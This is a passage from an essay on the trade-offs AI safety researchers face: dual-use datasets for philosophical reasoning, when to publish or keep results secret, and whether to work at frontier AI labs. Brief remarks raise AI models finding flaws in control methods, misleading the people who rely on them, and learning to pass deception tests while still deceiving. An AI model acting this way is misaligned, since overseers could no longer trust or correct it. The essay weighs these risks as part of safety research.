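- Conceptual reasoning overlaps with the skills needed for AI research.
- Outsiders are unlikely to speed up AI, because the labs have already found the easy improvements.

The critic argues that if conceptual reasoning and AI research rely on overlapping skills, and outsiders can easily improve models' conceptual reasoning, then some easy improvements to AI research must remain. A supporter could deny the overlap, but the critic doubts that anyone can train a model in philosophy without also making it better at other messy problems, such as choosing research directions or inventing new designs.

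A long reply under the post, apparently by Oesterheld, accepts all three claims. He gives the example of Ainu, a language with very few living speakers. One speaker could make AI models much better at debating ethics in Ainu, because companies have made little effort to teach models the language and easy improvements remain. That skill overlaps heavily with debating ethics in English, but the speaker would not make models much better at ethics in general.

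He also says that when his team tested older Claude models on decision theory, the models sometimes wrote things like "because 0>1, it's better to take action A", though he doesn't remember them failing at arithmetic like this elsewhere. In such a case the model already has the skill but doesn't use it when the subject is philosophy. A few examples could correct that without teaching it any new mathematics.

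Oesterheld concedes that new training techniques usually carry over to other subjects. He would rather build datasets, for instance by giving philosophers microphones to record their discussions, or adapt existing techniques to philosophy. If somebody invented a powerful general technique, he thinks other researchers or a later AI model would probably have found it soon anyway. He is more worried about skills that would help an AI seize power but companies aren't trying to train, such as finding flaws in the methods meant to control it.

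He argues more broadly that side effects on general capability are small compared with the good a researcher gives up by choosing a less useful project. In the earlier figures, a year of typical safety work was worth 526 minutes, so choosing a project half as useful loses 263 minutes, two and a half times the 104 minutes by which the corrections would speed up AI. On these numbers, a researcher who picks a much weaker project to avoid a small side effect makes things worse. If the side effect were ten times larger, she would be right to avoid it.

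### Which premises matter most

The trilemma isn't a contradiction unless the critic can also show that whatever makes conceptual reasoning easy to improve makes AI research easy to improve too. Companies have strong reasons to improve programming and weak ones to improve philosophy, so easy gains could remain in philosophy after they have run out in programming. If machine learning is not an efficient market, as Conjecture objects, there could be easy gains in both, but that doesn't show that a philosophy dataset would produce both.

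The overlap matters more, and the comparison with Ainu is weaker on this point. Labs don't need Ainu to build better AI, but they do need judgement about questions whose answers can't be reliably scored. In TasteVal, one leading model seemed to become less efficient when it had no scoring method. A critic model that could grade arguments about questions with no known answer might be especially useful to a lab, which might adapt it to grade research proposals and use the grades in training. Recordings of philosophers seem much less likely to help a lab in this way.

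The size of the benefit is also uncertain. If ordinary progress brings models close to the ceiling on LMCA within a year, the team can bring forward the skill that LMCA measures by at most about a year. Forethought's *Can AI do philosophy?* considers the possibility that superintelligent AI will be competent at philosophy by default, in which case work on AI for philosophy would mainly make AI competent sooner. Having the skill a few months earlier could still be valuable if those months come just before AI does most of the alignment research. But the steady rise in scores gives little support to the idea that ordinary training damages this kind of reasoning.

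The argument depends most on a premise outside the trilemma, that people will be able to trust the models that do this research. The critic thinks a lack of trust will limit automated alignment research more than a lack of skill, because it is hard to check alignment work by experiment. A model that reasons very well about alignment is of little use if it might be misleading the people who rely on it, and better reasoning could help it mislead them. The critic would rather work on trust directly, for example by making models less aware of being tested.

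Oesterheld replies that current models are already aligned enough to help. He finds Claude Opus 5.5 much more useful for experimental alignment work than Opus 4.1, and expects better conceptual reasoning to help in the same way if models stay about as aligned as they are now. This is a reasonable case for using models as assistants whose arguments people can check, but a much weaker one for handing the research over to them, which is the plan that most needs strong conceptual reasoning.

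The two also disagree about who would benefit from better models. A commenter argues that faster progress also brings more AI workers to safety research sooner, which partly makes up for the lost time. The critic answers that people trying to get a law through Congress would gain little from having models six months more advanced, while the labs would gain a lot. This is the same as Soares's objection, since more workers would not speed up legislation or an international agreement much.

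The team could at least measure the overlap by training one copy of a model on rated philosophical arguments and another on the same amount of unrelated text, then comparing them on alignment questions and on AI research tasks like those in TasteVal. If the first copy improved only on the alignment questions, the critic would have much less reason to worry about datasets. If it improved about equally on both, supporters could no longer call the work differential and would have to show that the help with alignment was worth the time lost.

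## Deciding what to publish and with whom to share it

The researcher has two unpublished results, the 10% saving and the corrections to the training text. For each, she has to decide whom to tell and how much.

### Five degrees of openness

A safety researcher could keep an idea entirely to herself. It can then leak only if she is careless, and she can always publish it later, whereas she can't take back a post once others have copied it. But she gets no criticism, so she may spend a year protecting an idea that doesn't work. If it does work, no other safety researcher can use it.

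A researcher can get criticism of an idea by telling a few named colleagues, but each of them might let the idea slip. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each has a 2% chance of doing so in any year. With five colleagues, the chance that the idea gets out within a year is 1 − 0.98^5, or about 10%.

A *trusted network* is a larger group whose members promise not to pass ideas on or use them to advance capability. This lets people with different skills build on the work. However, if each of 100 members has the same 2% chance of leaking an idea within a year, the chance that it leaks in that time is 87%. A network that size mostly just delays a leak, which may be enough if somebody else would have published the idea within a few months anyway. It also shuts out newcomers who don't yet know the right people.

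Conjecture's *Information Hazard Policy* sets up similar levels inside one company. Staff may discuss a secret project only with specific individuals, a private one with a looser group, and a public one with anyone. Before speaking, they consider whether the other person needs to know. If somebody asks them directly, they should admit they are following a secrecy policy and explain why.

She could also publish her finding without the method, by announcing that a different order of text saves 10% but not which order. Readers would learn that the saving is possible, but they couldn't check it. Withholding a method protects it only if it is hard to rediscover, and hers probably isn't. Anyone with an AI agent and some chips would learn from her announcement that the search was worth paying for.

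Publishing everything gets a researcher the most criticism, credit and reuse, but keeps none of the work private. How far the work spreads still depends on where she publishes it. Hobbhahn and Chan (2023), in *Should we publish mechanistic interpretability research?*, rank forum posts lowest, then preprints, then conference papers, by effort and likely readership. They think LessWrong and the Alignment Forum probably have the highest share of readers who care about alignment. But a post can also reach other readers, as when one by the interpretability researcher Neel Nanda circulated widely among academics after his Twitter thread about it went viral.

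### MIRI's closed research

MIRI moved most of its work to the closed end of this range in 2018. Nate Soares, then its director, explained why in the *2018 Update*. MIRI was trying to replace confused ideas about intelligence and alignment with clear ones, and he thought it was very hard to predict what a clear idea would lead to.

An insight might resemble interval arithmetic, which calculates with an upper and a lower bound in place of each number. This keeps rounding errors within known limits but doesn't make a computer faster, so its inventor could safely tell everyone. Or it might resemble probability theory, which can't recognise a cat in a photograph by itself but was central to discovering methods that can. Finding out where an insight leads can take years, so Soares wanted potentially very long delays before release.

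He also thought secrecy helped people think. MIRI's researchers had noticed themselves shying away from ideas whose consequences they hadn't checked, and they reported thinking more freely at retreats where everyone knew that nothing they said would be shared outside. That is believable, but they already feared that their ideas might be dangerous, and a researcher without that fear would gain less from secrecy.

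Soares expected the policy to make it harder for MIRI to recruit, raise money, get criticism from outsiders and help others working on the same problems. He still predicted that its research would go faster overall. In December 2020 MIRI announced that this line of research had largely failed.

Outsiders can't tell how much secrecy had to do with that, but a later project shows how secrecy could do damage. Thomas Kwa worked at MIRI from September 2022 to September 2023, on a small team that Soares loosely mentored, and later joined METR. He recalled MIRI's fear that its way of thinking would spread to OpenAI. In *Thomas Kwa's MIRI research experience* (2023), he judged that "we were overly cautious with infosec" (information security).

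The team needed Soares's approval to pass on anything he had told them. They could share their own ideas freely, but the project's purpose was to absorb his way of thinking, so they could hardly tell which ideas were their own. Before sharing anything, they would have had to trace where each part came from, and this discouraged them from sharing at all. Soares also kept most of his own ideas from the team, because they were close to capability insights and he thought the team's chance of success was too small to justify the risk.

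When Kwa and his collaborators did talk to Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, he pointed out so many problems that Kwa would have left the project sooner if he had known about them. The main problem was that their ideas were too similar to those of other computer scientists for them to expect easy discoveries.

Jeremy Gillen, who joined the same team in 2023, found the rules "basically reasonable" and said he had learned more there than at any other time in his life. Kwa also blamed inexperience and poor communication with Soares, so secrecy was one of several causes. But a project that is failing for other reasons benefits most from having an outsider point out early that it is failing.

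Kwa suggested instead that a group work in public until it produces impressive results, then work in private, since a breakthrough is unlikely to come all at once. But people notice when a group stops publishing. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov saw that papers on nuclear fission had vanished from Western journals, concluded that the Americans were working on a bomb, and wrote to Stalin.

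The policy's effect on MIRI's influence is harder to establish. A commenter under *I Would Have Solved Alignment, But I Was Worried* says that MIRI had a head start in AI safety but no longer leads the conversation, and partly blames its lack of significant publications since the mid-2010s. That lack of publications began before the policy did. Soares had also written in 2018 that MIRI was no longer trying to influence the wider field, and the labs' own safety teams would have overshadowed it anyway. MIRI reached a large audience again in 2025 with *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by Yudkowsky and Soares that didn't depend on secret research. The policy very likely reduced MIRI's influence on technical work, because nobody can build on results they haven't seen, but the size of the reduction is unknown.

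### Which interpretability results to publish

Hobbhahn and Chan wrote their essay because people worried that understanding networks better would also help others build stronger ones. They think no single rule fits the whole field, and that the decision to publish should depend mainly on how easily the work advances alignment compared with capability. A foundational insight into how networks function carries the most risk, because it could change how people design or train them. A method that only detects something, such as a *probe* that reads a fact off a model's internal activity, carries less risk. A new example of a known mechanism carries very little.

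They advise researchers to show risky results to a few trusted people first and to publish the rest widely. Most of the direct benefit to alignment comes from a fairly small community working on similar problems, so a limited release preserves much of it, but it attracts fewer recruits to the field and brings academics fewer of the citations they need. They also warn that a few findings matter far more than all the others, so a researcher who has published five minor results without harm knows little about what a major one would do.

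Safety researchers also have good reason to keep some tests for deception unpublished, even if those tests reveal little about building stronger models. If researchers publish every test, developers may train models against them, and the models may learn to pass while deceiving people in ways that nobody tests for.

One commenter on the essay argued that publishing interpretability work must help safety progress relative to capability, because so few people work on interpretability and so many on capability. The commenter also thought that LessWrong rewards caution more than is reasonable. Lucius Bushnaq, one of several researchers whom Hobbhahn and Chan invited to contribute, answered in effect that interpretability looks harmless only because it still works poorly. He thinks alignment requires understanding a language model well enough to write one about as good as GPT-2 by hand, without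 any training, and he expects anyone who understood that much to be able to improve capability massively.

Somebody then asked whether to publish a hypothetical tool that explained every mechanism in a network. The commenter who favoured publishing was unsure, because the main point of publishing is to speed up interpretability research, and such a tool would have more or less completed it. Even on this view, the argument for publishing weakens as the research succeeds.

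Another commenter guessed that publishing norms could change the speed of capability progress by about 10%, which is six months if AGI is five years away. That guess seems far too high for norms that only safety researchers follow, since the earlier estimate for 1,000 of them was about 56 days even if they posted everything. It might be about right if the labs and universities that do most capability research followed the same norms.

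Nanda thinks choosing the right project matters more than choosing what to publish. If publishing a result would do harm, the researcher who found it should probably have worked on something else. Stephen Casper, another contributor, mostly agrees. This is sensible advice for someone planning a project, but it doesn't help the researcher who found the 10% saving by accident.

### Closing research as it becomes dangerous

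In *If interpretability research goes well, it may get dangerous* (2023), Soares argued for a milder form of secrecy in interpretability than MIRI's own policy. He thought the field was not yet close to insights that would significantly improve capability, and that secrecy would stunt its growth. But he expected it to stumble on serious capability improvements before it was good enough to make a real difference to safety. He thought it would need to go private before that happened. He wanted researchers at different organisations to form a network, promise not to use their understanding to push the frontier, and share freely with one another. He also said that people who want secrecy should first seek it for open capability research, which does much more harm.

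The forum user 1a3orn replied that this treats interpretability as a search for a big insight, when much of it is building tools. Tools get better because thousands of people use them, complain about them and fix small faults, as happened with cars and the software libraries for training neural networks. 1a3orn would accept capability arriving six months sooner in exchange for good tools that let everybody look inside their models.

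A small group can develop an insight in private without losing much, but a tool that only 20 people use will probably stay bad. A lab could publish its tool but keep its findings private. This protects the findings less than it seems to, because other people can use the tool on the same kind of model.

In *Trying to disambiguate different questions about whether RLHF is "good"*, Buck Shlegeris (2022) thought that improving RLHF itself, for instance by making it work with fewer human judgements, probably helps alignment but may also boost capability. He therefore thought people should do this work privately, or at least not promote the results heavily to attract funding. He was much keener on research that uses RLHF as a building block for better supervision, such as having AI systems help people judge other AI systems.

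A commenter made a strong objection to treating the two kinds of research differently. If RLHF needed fewer judgements, developers could afford to get them from experts with plenty of time to think, which might help alignment as much as several rounds of debate in front of hurried amateurs. Some of the work that Shlegeris favoured would also make chatbots easier to sell, for example by training them not to give offensive answers.

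His worry about publishing has held up better. Five months later the Stanford group published DPO, its simpler alternative to RLHF, and developers of large models soon adopted it. If the group had kept DPO private, other developers would have had to discover it themselves or keep using RLHF.

### Waiting for somebody else to publish

Steven Byrnes replied to *I Would Have Solved Alignment, But I Was Worried* at length, case by case. If the builders of AGI are bound to discover an idea, his rule is to wait for somebody else to publish it. He considers not publishing "a clear win" in such cases.

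Byrnes defends the rule in *"Endgame Safety" for AGI*. Suppose he knows X, a key ingredient of AGI, and a colleague could use X to work out Y, an idea for alignment. Byrnes would tell the colleague to work on something else until X appears, since there is plenty of other useful work, or to plan for each possible answer. He says that hurrying towards AGI to start on such problems would be like putting every alignment researcher into hibernation for several years. They would wake up at the same stage, without the work they could have done in the meantime.

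The rule suits the 10% saving quite well. AGI doesn't require that trick, so perhaps nobody will ever publish it, but no safety project depends on it either.

It works badly when Y takes a long time. In the same essay, Byrnes himself agrees with Soares that extra people can't speed up some safety research, and adds that persuading the rest of the field can take years more. Suppose Y takes four years once somebody knows X, other people would publish X three years from now, and labs need at least two years to build AGI after they learn X. What she should do then depends on whether X is the last thing labs are missing or something else, such as unfinished data centres, would delay AGI until year five anyway.

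| Her choice | If X is the last missing piece | If something else delays AGI until year 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Publish X now | AGI in year 2, Y in year 4: too late | AGI in year 5, Y in year 4: in time |
| Wait for others to publish X | AGI in year 5, Y in year 7: too late | AGI in year 5, Y in year 7: too late |
| Tell only the people who could work on Y | AGI in year 5, Y in year 4: in time | AGI in year 5, Y in year 4: in time |

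Telling a few people is the best choice here if at least one of them can work out Y and X stays secret for three years. Waiting is never the best choice. If each person has a 2% chance of leaking X each year, a group of five would keep it secret for three years 74% of the time, and a network of 100 would almost never do so.

The rule also assumes that whoever finds X next will publish it, but a leading lab may well keep it secret. Byrnes is happy with that, because the lab's own safety team could then work on Y and the lab would have room to go more slowly. But outsiders would wait for a paper that never came, and they couldn't check whether the lab had slowed down. *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical* also warns that the few people who control a secret superhuman AI might use it to seize power. Its author used to think that openness was bad for humanity because it would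 intensify the race.

A researcher who is certain that others will publish the same result still has to decide whether to publish now. If they will publish next month, her choice makes little difference. If they will take ten years, publishing now could do great harm, but waiting could delay safety work that depends on the result by ten years. She has to judge both how long the head start would be and whether safety researchers or the labs would gain more from it.

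### When several people have the same idea

Four other groups may already have found the 10% saving and decided to say nothing. If so, their silence achieves nothing once she posts it. In *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) analyse situations like this, in which any one member of a group can act for everybody. The members all want what is best, but each can misjudge it, and whoever most overestimates the benefit decides for all of them. Something similar happens at auctions, where the highest bidder has often overestimated what the item is worth.

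Let p be the chance that one person mistakes a harmful release for a good one. If N people judge independently, the chance that at least one of them releases it is:

P = 1 − (1 − p)^N

Suppose releasing the trick has a true value of −1, on a scale where zero means no net effect, and each person's estimate is typically off by 1 in either direction. If the errors are normally distributed, p is about 16%. The table compares the results when each person decides alone with those when they average their estimates and act together.

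| People who have the idea | Chance of release if each decides alone | Chance of release if they act on their average |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16% | 16% |
| 2 | 29% | 8% |
| 5 | 58% | 1.3% |
| 10 | 82% | Less than 0.1% |

When five people talk to one another, the chance of a harmful release falls from 58% to 1.3%. If the release would do good, with a true value of +1, they would still go ahead 98.7% of the time.

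The figures assume that the five make independent mistakes. If they all took their views from the same forum posts, their average would be hardly better than one person's guess, so the researcher learns more by asking someone who tends to disagree with her. She may not know who else has found the trick, but she can still ask people who haven't, and describe its size and likely uses without revealing the new order.

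If she can't safely ask anyone, she can require a larger expected benefit before she publishes. Bostrom and colleagues calculated how much larger, assuming that good and bad initiatives are equally common and that people's errors are typically as large as the real differences between initiatives. On a scale like the one above, if two people are able to act, each should do so only if they estimate the benefit at more than 0.54. With four people, the threshold is 1. They also suggest imagining a majority vote among everyone able to act and following the likely result.

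The opposite mistake occurs when a release needs everybody's consent, because the most pessimistic person then decides for everyone. Conjecture's policy required all members of a secret project and a coordinator to agree before sharing it with a wider group. If five members and a coordinator judge an idea whose true value is +1, each has an 84% chance of seeing that it is good, but all six agree only 35% of the time. A majority vote avoids both mistakes.

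*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* objects that people who acted alone, like Harriet Tubman, have often done a great deal of good, and that punishment, loyalty and conformity already hold most people back. Bostrom and colleagues largely agree about the history. They discuss Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War although most colleagues with the same access would presumably have voted against it. But they suspect that modern science restrains people less, because it rewards whoever publishes first. That is true of most university researchers, but at MIRI the pressure was against publishing, and Kwa's team needed encouragement to speak.

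The researcher works at a university, so she has more reason to distrust her wish to publish than her wish to wait. She could describe the 10% saving to two or three people, including at least one who usually favours openness, and keep it private unless most of them see a safety benefit she has missed. The corrections can make models more truthful only if other people use them, which is a strong reason to publish them in full. She could leave out her idea of correcting text about mathematics and programming, but she should first ask the same people how obvious it is. If they all think of it as soon as they hear about the corrections, leaving it out would not keep it secret, and she has to weigh its risk when deciding whether to publish the corrections at all.

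## Deciding whether to work at a leading lab

Suppose the researcher publishes her corrections, and a leading lab offers her a choice of two jobs. She could help choose and order the training text for its next model, or join a safety team that studies why models mislead people. She could also stay at her university.

### What each kind of job adds

Of the work done at a leading lab, capabilities research is the most likely to bring AGI closer. In *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* (2023), the careers nonprofit 80,000 Hours guesses that training larger models on more data speeds AI up most, and that fine-tuning and applications matter less. It last revised this advice substantially in August 2024, and the ranking looks a little dated because labs now improve their models so much through reinforcement learning after pretraining.

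A rough estimate of how much one researcher speeds up AI helps to compare the jobs. In 80,000 Hours' podcast episode *#184* (2024), Zvi Mowshowitz guessed that hundreds of people, or perhaps a few thousand, were directly advancing the frontier. If there are 1,000, one more raises research labour by 0.1%. By Tadepalli's formula, in which progress depends on labour to the power of 0.55, that speeds up progress by about 0.055%. A year at this faster pace brings AGI forward by about 4.8 hours, and five years by about 24 hours. If there are 3,000 people, five years brings it forward by about eight hours.

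Infrastructure and product jobs are harder to classify. An engineer who makes all of a lab's experiments use 1% less computing power in effect gives the lab 1% more of it. By the same formula, that is worth about 0.8% more researchers, or four more at a lab with 500. Sales and marketing staff don't improve models, but they help pay for new ones. 80,000 Hours advises people to avoid all these jobs unless they trust the company enough to want it to succeed. It makes an exception for information security, because preventing the theft of a powerful model is useful even if the company that owns it is irresponsible.

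Safety researchers at a lab can use its best models, its computing power and its unpublished knowledge, and their results can go straight into products. These same advantages let them speed up AI. If RLHF brought AGI forward by ten days, and about 50 people were well placed to develop it, each of them accounts for about five hours. The earlier estimate for a rare large discovery outside the labs was less than an hour per researcher.

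| Job | AGI brought forward over about five years | Likely effect on safety |
|---|---|---|
| Capability research at a lab | 24 hours | Little directly, though the skills may help later |
| Infrastructure and product work at a lab | Anything from almost nothing to several days | Little, apart from security |
| Safety research at a lab | 5 hours | Possibly large, if the lab uses the results |
| Safety research elsewhere | Less than 1 hour | Possibly large, if the problem doesn't need private models |

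The order of these estimates is more believable than their exact sizes. The 24-hour estimate also assumes that the lab gains an extra person. If it would otherwise have hired somebody 80% as good, she adds only a fifth as much, unless that person joins a rival lab. 80,000 Hours is not persuaded by this argument for taking the job. An offer is some evidence that she would do the job better than the next candidate, and the high salaries suggest that labs are short of good people.

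### The case for staying out

In the best-known appeal, *Request: stop advancing AI capabilities* (2023), Nate Soares asked people who advance frontier AI directly, and for its own sake, to stop. He believes that AGI will kill everyone if anyone builds it before people understand what they are doing. He did not ask them to stop forever, because he thinks humanity must build AGI eventually.

One commenter objected that everyone would claim Soares's exemption for alignment work with regretted side effects, so no reader would think the request applied to them. Soares had already conceded that some people who want to do capability research will find a way to call it alignment. Another commenter answered that plenty of people openly consider faster AI a good thing and so don't need the exemption. That is true, but those people also have the least reason to do what Soares asks. The request applies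 most strongly to someone like the researcher, who takes the danger seriously and could hardly describe ordering a lab's training text as alignment work.

A job-seeker commenting on the post asked about less clear cases, such as building web pages for OpenAI or infrastructure for a weaker company. One person replied that they recommended working on applications of existing AI, but advised against working for a company that is advancing the frontier, even on its web pages.

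Conjecture argues that anyone who defends capability work should have an "overwhelming" case rather than just a convincing one. It compares such work to stealing, which most people accept is occasionally necessary, but only for a very good reason. Capability work also brings money and prestige, so people will look harder for arguments in its favour.

In a reply to Steven Byrnes, *I Would Have Solved Alignment* argues that frightened people have the opposite bias, dismissing uncertain benefits, such as lending credibility to warnings, but readily believing in uncertain harms, such as a paper that speeds up AI. Both biases probably exist, in different people. Someone with a very large salary offer is more at risk of the one Conjecture describes. But hardly any career decision could meet a standard of overwhelming proof, including the decision to do safety research.

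Conjecture also argues that small gains made early have large effects later, because AI progress is exponential until a technique reaches its limits. This doesn't follow from exponential growth alone. If efficiency improves sixfold every year, a 10% gain brings every later level of efficiency forward by 19 days, whether it comes now or in five years. Early gains matter more only if better AI also speeds up AI research. In an extreme case, where doubling AI's ability halves the time left until AGI, a 10% gain brings AGI forward by 11 months if it is ten years away and by one month if it is one year away. Labs now use AI for a good deal of their research, so the argument is stronger than when Conjecture made it in 2023, although the early years, when gains would have mattered most, have passed.

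In *AI: Practical Advice for the Worried* (2023), Mowshowitz warned that people who go into AI to help usually end up on capability work. In the podcast episode a year later, he said it was reasonable to take a safety job at a lab if the person had checked that the work was real safety work and would quit if asked to do something harmful. But he called it "indefensible and insane" for anyone who shares his fears to build frontier models in the hope of gaining influence or a better CV.

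His main objection is that such a person would be directly building what creates the danger. He also thinks workplaces change people. He says somebody who spends three years at such a company will often leave a different person, and that even billionaires rarely keep the principles they started with. He draws on his own experience and his long series of essays about corporate life, which is weak evidence for a prediction about safety researchers. The MATS alumni survey found very few alumni working on capabilities, but it covered too short a period to settle this.

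*Why I think it's net harmful to do technical safety research at AGI labs* objects even to the safety jobs, and critics of the labs often add that safety teams make it easier for a company to justify building the next model. RLHF is their best example. The objection is much weaker for work that a company can't sell, such as a test that gives it a reason to delay a release.

### What withdrawal costs

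*I Would Have Solved Alignment* argues that if everyone who worries about AI left the labs, the labs would still exist, and people who don't worry would build AGI. There would be fewer alignment jobs, and the remaining researchers would have weaker models and less computing power. The people who build frontier systems would also be less interested in reading their work. The post even says that capability work at any of the three main labs seems clearly beneficial.

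Byrnes accepted most of these costs as real, but pointed out that the labs would presumably also make less progress without these people. He also doubted the post's claim that the first AGI will probably come from people taking the "utmost caution". He could imagine companies being either much less or much more careful than they were in 2023.

Events since then support his doubts. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon left Anthropic because he thought neither it nor its competitors were acting responsibly. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Researcher Resigns With Warning About the Dangers of AI Development* (2026) notes that both Anthropic and OpenAI had already lost prominent staff over safety. David Robinson, who worked on safety at OpenAI, left soon afterwards because he thought the company was not showing "the level of care" that AI needs, according to LampLighter's post *AI Safety Employee Quits, Calls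 for Nuclear-Level Safeguards* (2026). People who resign are not typical of the staff, but they have seen more of how the labs work than most critics have.

Working outside a lab probably restricts a researcher's access to models less than it used to. By December 2026 the best open-weight model was only about three months behind the best public one, so an outsider can examine the internals of a model that was recently close to the frontier. She still can't study a model that a lab hasn't released, or see how it was trained. That matters a lot for some projects, including research on why a particular lab's models mislead people.

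The argument about credibility is less one-sided than the post suggests. The post's writer says governments will act only if leading AI researchers take the danger seriously, and points to the famous names at the top of a 2023 statement on extinction risk. One commenter thinks people believe Stuart Russell and Yoshua Bengio because they work outside the top labs, and replied that a field whose members mostly depend on AGI companies for their pay would look less trustworthy. The writer credits the two professors' published research instead, and answered that discouraging capability research now will leave fewer professors like them later. The commenter thought this would take decades to matter. Another reader pointed out that expert opinion can also shift when talented people publicly refuse to do the work.

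Coxon's resignation gave some support to both sides. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*, reports that others had left labs with similar warnings, but that this time important staff who were still at Anthropic publicly agreed. An outside critic could not have produced this warning, because it drew on both a departing employee and current staff. However, Hiscott and Hendrycks credit part of the surge in attention to the heads of the companies, who also called for a slowdown. Coxon's resignation is also only one case, and a researcher can use this form of protest only once at a given company.

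Byrnes recommends deciding each case separately and continuing to check the decision. He says someone who joins OpenAI to promote safety should ask after a while what they are working on, whether they have promoted safety, and whether social pressure from colleagues is changing their views. The post's writer thought most people would do more good if they stopped worrying about timelines. Byrnes replied that some choices speed AI up a great deal for almost no benefit, and that people can't spot these if they have decided in advance not to look. He is right, and the table gives a reason to look hardest at the jobs in its first two rows.

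### Building skill without claiming to help

A newcomer may want a capability job for what she can learn. *Critch on career advice for junior AI-x-risk-concerned researchers* (2018) reproduces an email on this by Andrew Critch, an AI safety researcher. He disliked the common advice that people who care about safety should go into capability research, though he made an exception for very junior people who need the practice. He feared that people who followed the advice would start pretending, to themselves or others, that their work was relevant to safety. Companies would then fill up with concerned people, and everyone would assume that somebody was dealing with the problem. He wasn't worried that they would speed AI up or fail to change a company's culture.

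Critch had seen this among environmental scientists, some of whom study the roots of an obscure tree and tell themselves they are working on climate change. If he asks how the research will help, they say it seems relevant somehow, or describe a long chain of possible effects. He contrasts them with scientists who have at least roughly estimated their chance of soon finding a bacterium that could safely remove carbon from the air. He doesn't object to studying tree roots, as long as nobody counts it as climate work.

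He also thought that wanting to be near dangerous technology in order to make it safe leads people to start rival companies. Richard Ngo's history of the three labs, written eight years later, describes much the same thing.

Critch's advice to an individual differs from his advice to people who give career advice. He doesn't discourage her from capability research. He tells her to enter a good graduate programme and learn whatever helps her personally understand safety, without claiming that it helps anyone else. Once she can contribute, he says, she should choose work for its effect on the world.

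A commenter objected that safety research and capability research are hard to tell apart. Teaching models to learn from fewer examples looks like capability research, but it might also let an AI learn what people value without an enormous set of examples. Critch's distinction still holds, because it concerns honesty more than subject matter. It is fine for a person who works on learning from few examples to say either that she has estimated the benefit for safety or that she hasn't and is doing it for the practice.

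His advice fits a university better than a lab. A graduate student practising in 2018 was unlikely to advance the frontier, but someone who practises on a lab's next model in 2026 is working on it directly. One expert whom 80,000 Hours consulted argued that one more person adds only 1/6,000 to the field, because about 6,000 authors attended NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference, in 2021. But most of those authors were not building frontier models. If 1,000 people are, the fraction should be 1/1,000, which is six times as large.

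We can roughly estimate how much safety progress a researcher gives up by learning at a lab. Suppose AGI is ten years away and, as in the earlier example where safety needs 20 years, each hour sooner that AGI arrives cancels two hours of safety progress. A typical safety researcher contributes 8.8 hours of progress a year, or 88 over the ten years. If she spends the first two years on capability research, she has eight years left for safety, worth 70 hours, and speeding up AGI cancels 19 of those hours. To make up for the loss, she must be about 50% more productive in those eight years than she would have been otherwise. If she spends the two years at a company that doesn't push the frontier, she needs to be only 25% more productive.

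A gain of 50% is possible for a beginner with a good mentor, but much less likely for somebody who can already pass a leading lab's interviews. Mowshowitz and 80,000 Hours point out that people can learn machine learning at companies that build products on existing models. 80,000 Hours also suggests universities, government institutes and nonprofits such as METR and Redwood Research.

### What advisers say and what people have done

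80,000 Hours thinks some safety, policy and security jobs at labs are among the best available to the right person, and that most other jobs there mainly speed AI up. It bases this on three surveys of people it considers experts, who disagreed unusually widely. In the podcast episode, host Rob Wiblin said that some people whose advice he normally trusts think it is insane to take a capability job at a lab, while others think it is insane not to take any job there. Because 80,000 Hours chose whom to survey, the surveys don't show what share of safety researchers holds either view.

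Its *What should you do next?*, a page from 2026, focuses on people who already work at a lab and says their influence "may disappear soon". It reports that OpenAI employees raised concerns about the company's political activities and won some commitments. It also describes two people who left OpenAI and used what they knew elsewhere. Jade Leung, who led its governance work, is now chief technology officer of the UK government's AI Security Institute. Daniel Kokotajlo founded a nonprofit that forecasts AI progress. An adviser picked these successes to encourage others, but they show that a job at a lab need not lead to a career in capability research.

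People have also moved the other way without joining a lab first. In April 2025 Tamay Besiroglu, a co-founder of Epoch AI, announced a company called Mechanize with his Epoch colleagues Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett. Mechanize builds simulated workplaces where AI systems can learn to do people's jobs, and its stated aim is to automate the whole economy. Fortune reports that Holly Elmore, who runs the campaign group PauseAI US, called Besiroglu a traitor.

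The founders of Mechanize came from a nonprofit, so pressure inside a lab can't explain their move from safety to capability, though the case is often cited as a warning about such drift. Mowshowitz, in *You Better Mechanize* (2025), strongly disagreed with many of their beliefs about AI. They may simply have acted on those beliefs, and knowledge of how AI progresses is useful to anyone who wants to speed it up. The case is better evidence that a safety organisation has limited influence over its own staff.

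The philosopher Joe Carlsmith gives the most detailed public account of a decision to join a leading lab. In November 2025, after almost seven years at Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety, he left to help Anthropic decide how its Claude models should behave. He thinks there is at least a 10% chance that technology like Anthropic's destroys humanity's future, and that no company has an adequate plan for superintelligence. He still expects Anthropic to do more good than harm, although he is less sure than he would like to be. He also thinks his own work there could be worthwhile even if the company does harm overall.

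Before starting at Anthropic, Carlsmith agreed with the company that he needs its approval only for public writing about his work there. He can write freely about other subjects if he makes clear that he speaks for himself. He plans to stay in touch with people who hold other views, and to keep his spending low enough that he could comfortably leave or cope with a fall in the value of his shares. If he can't write as much as he wants to, he will treat that as a strong reason to leave. He admits that he is adding to a worrying concentration of safety researchers at one company.

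These precautions are sensible, and more than most people take. Their weakness is that Carlsmith will have to judge for himself whether to leave, and a job can change a person's judgement without their noticing. He accepts some of this risk because he wants to stay free to learn from his new colleagues. Publishing his reasons helps, because other people can compare what he does with what he wrote.

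Contracts can be a problem too. OpenAI used financial pressure to get departing staff to sign agreements not to criticise the company or reveal that the agreements existed. It stopped in May 2024 after a public outcry. Pay at labs also often rewards people for staying, and 80,000 Hours has found that some stay longer than they think they should.

Temperament matters as well. *Dual-Useness is a Ratio* says it is important to get people who are cautious about alignment into the labs, where some alignment methods are easier to study. It expects people who readily drop ideas to do best there. They can abandon a project that turns out to help capability more than safety, while someone with a single idea has to defend it or leave.

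The researcher should probably turn down the job on training text. She already trains models well, so she is unlikely to learn enough to make up for speeding up AI, and the job has no direct benefit for safety. The safety job is harder to decide on. It makes sense if she needs the lab's private models to find out why they mislead people, and if the lab is likely to act on what she finds. Otherwise she can do similar work at her university with an open-weight model.

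### Questions to answer before joining and again each year

She should write down her answers before she accepts, give a copy to someone outside the company, and review them with that person every year.

- What will she do in an ordinary week? After a year, she should check this against what she actually did. 80,000 Hours has heard of companies encouraging applicants for safety jobs to try for other roles.
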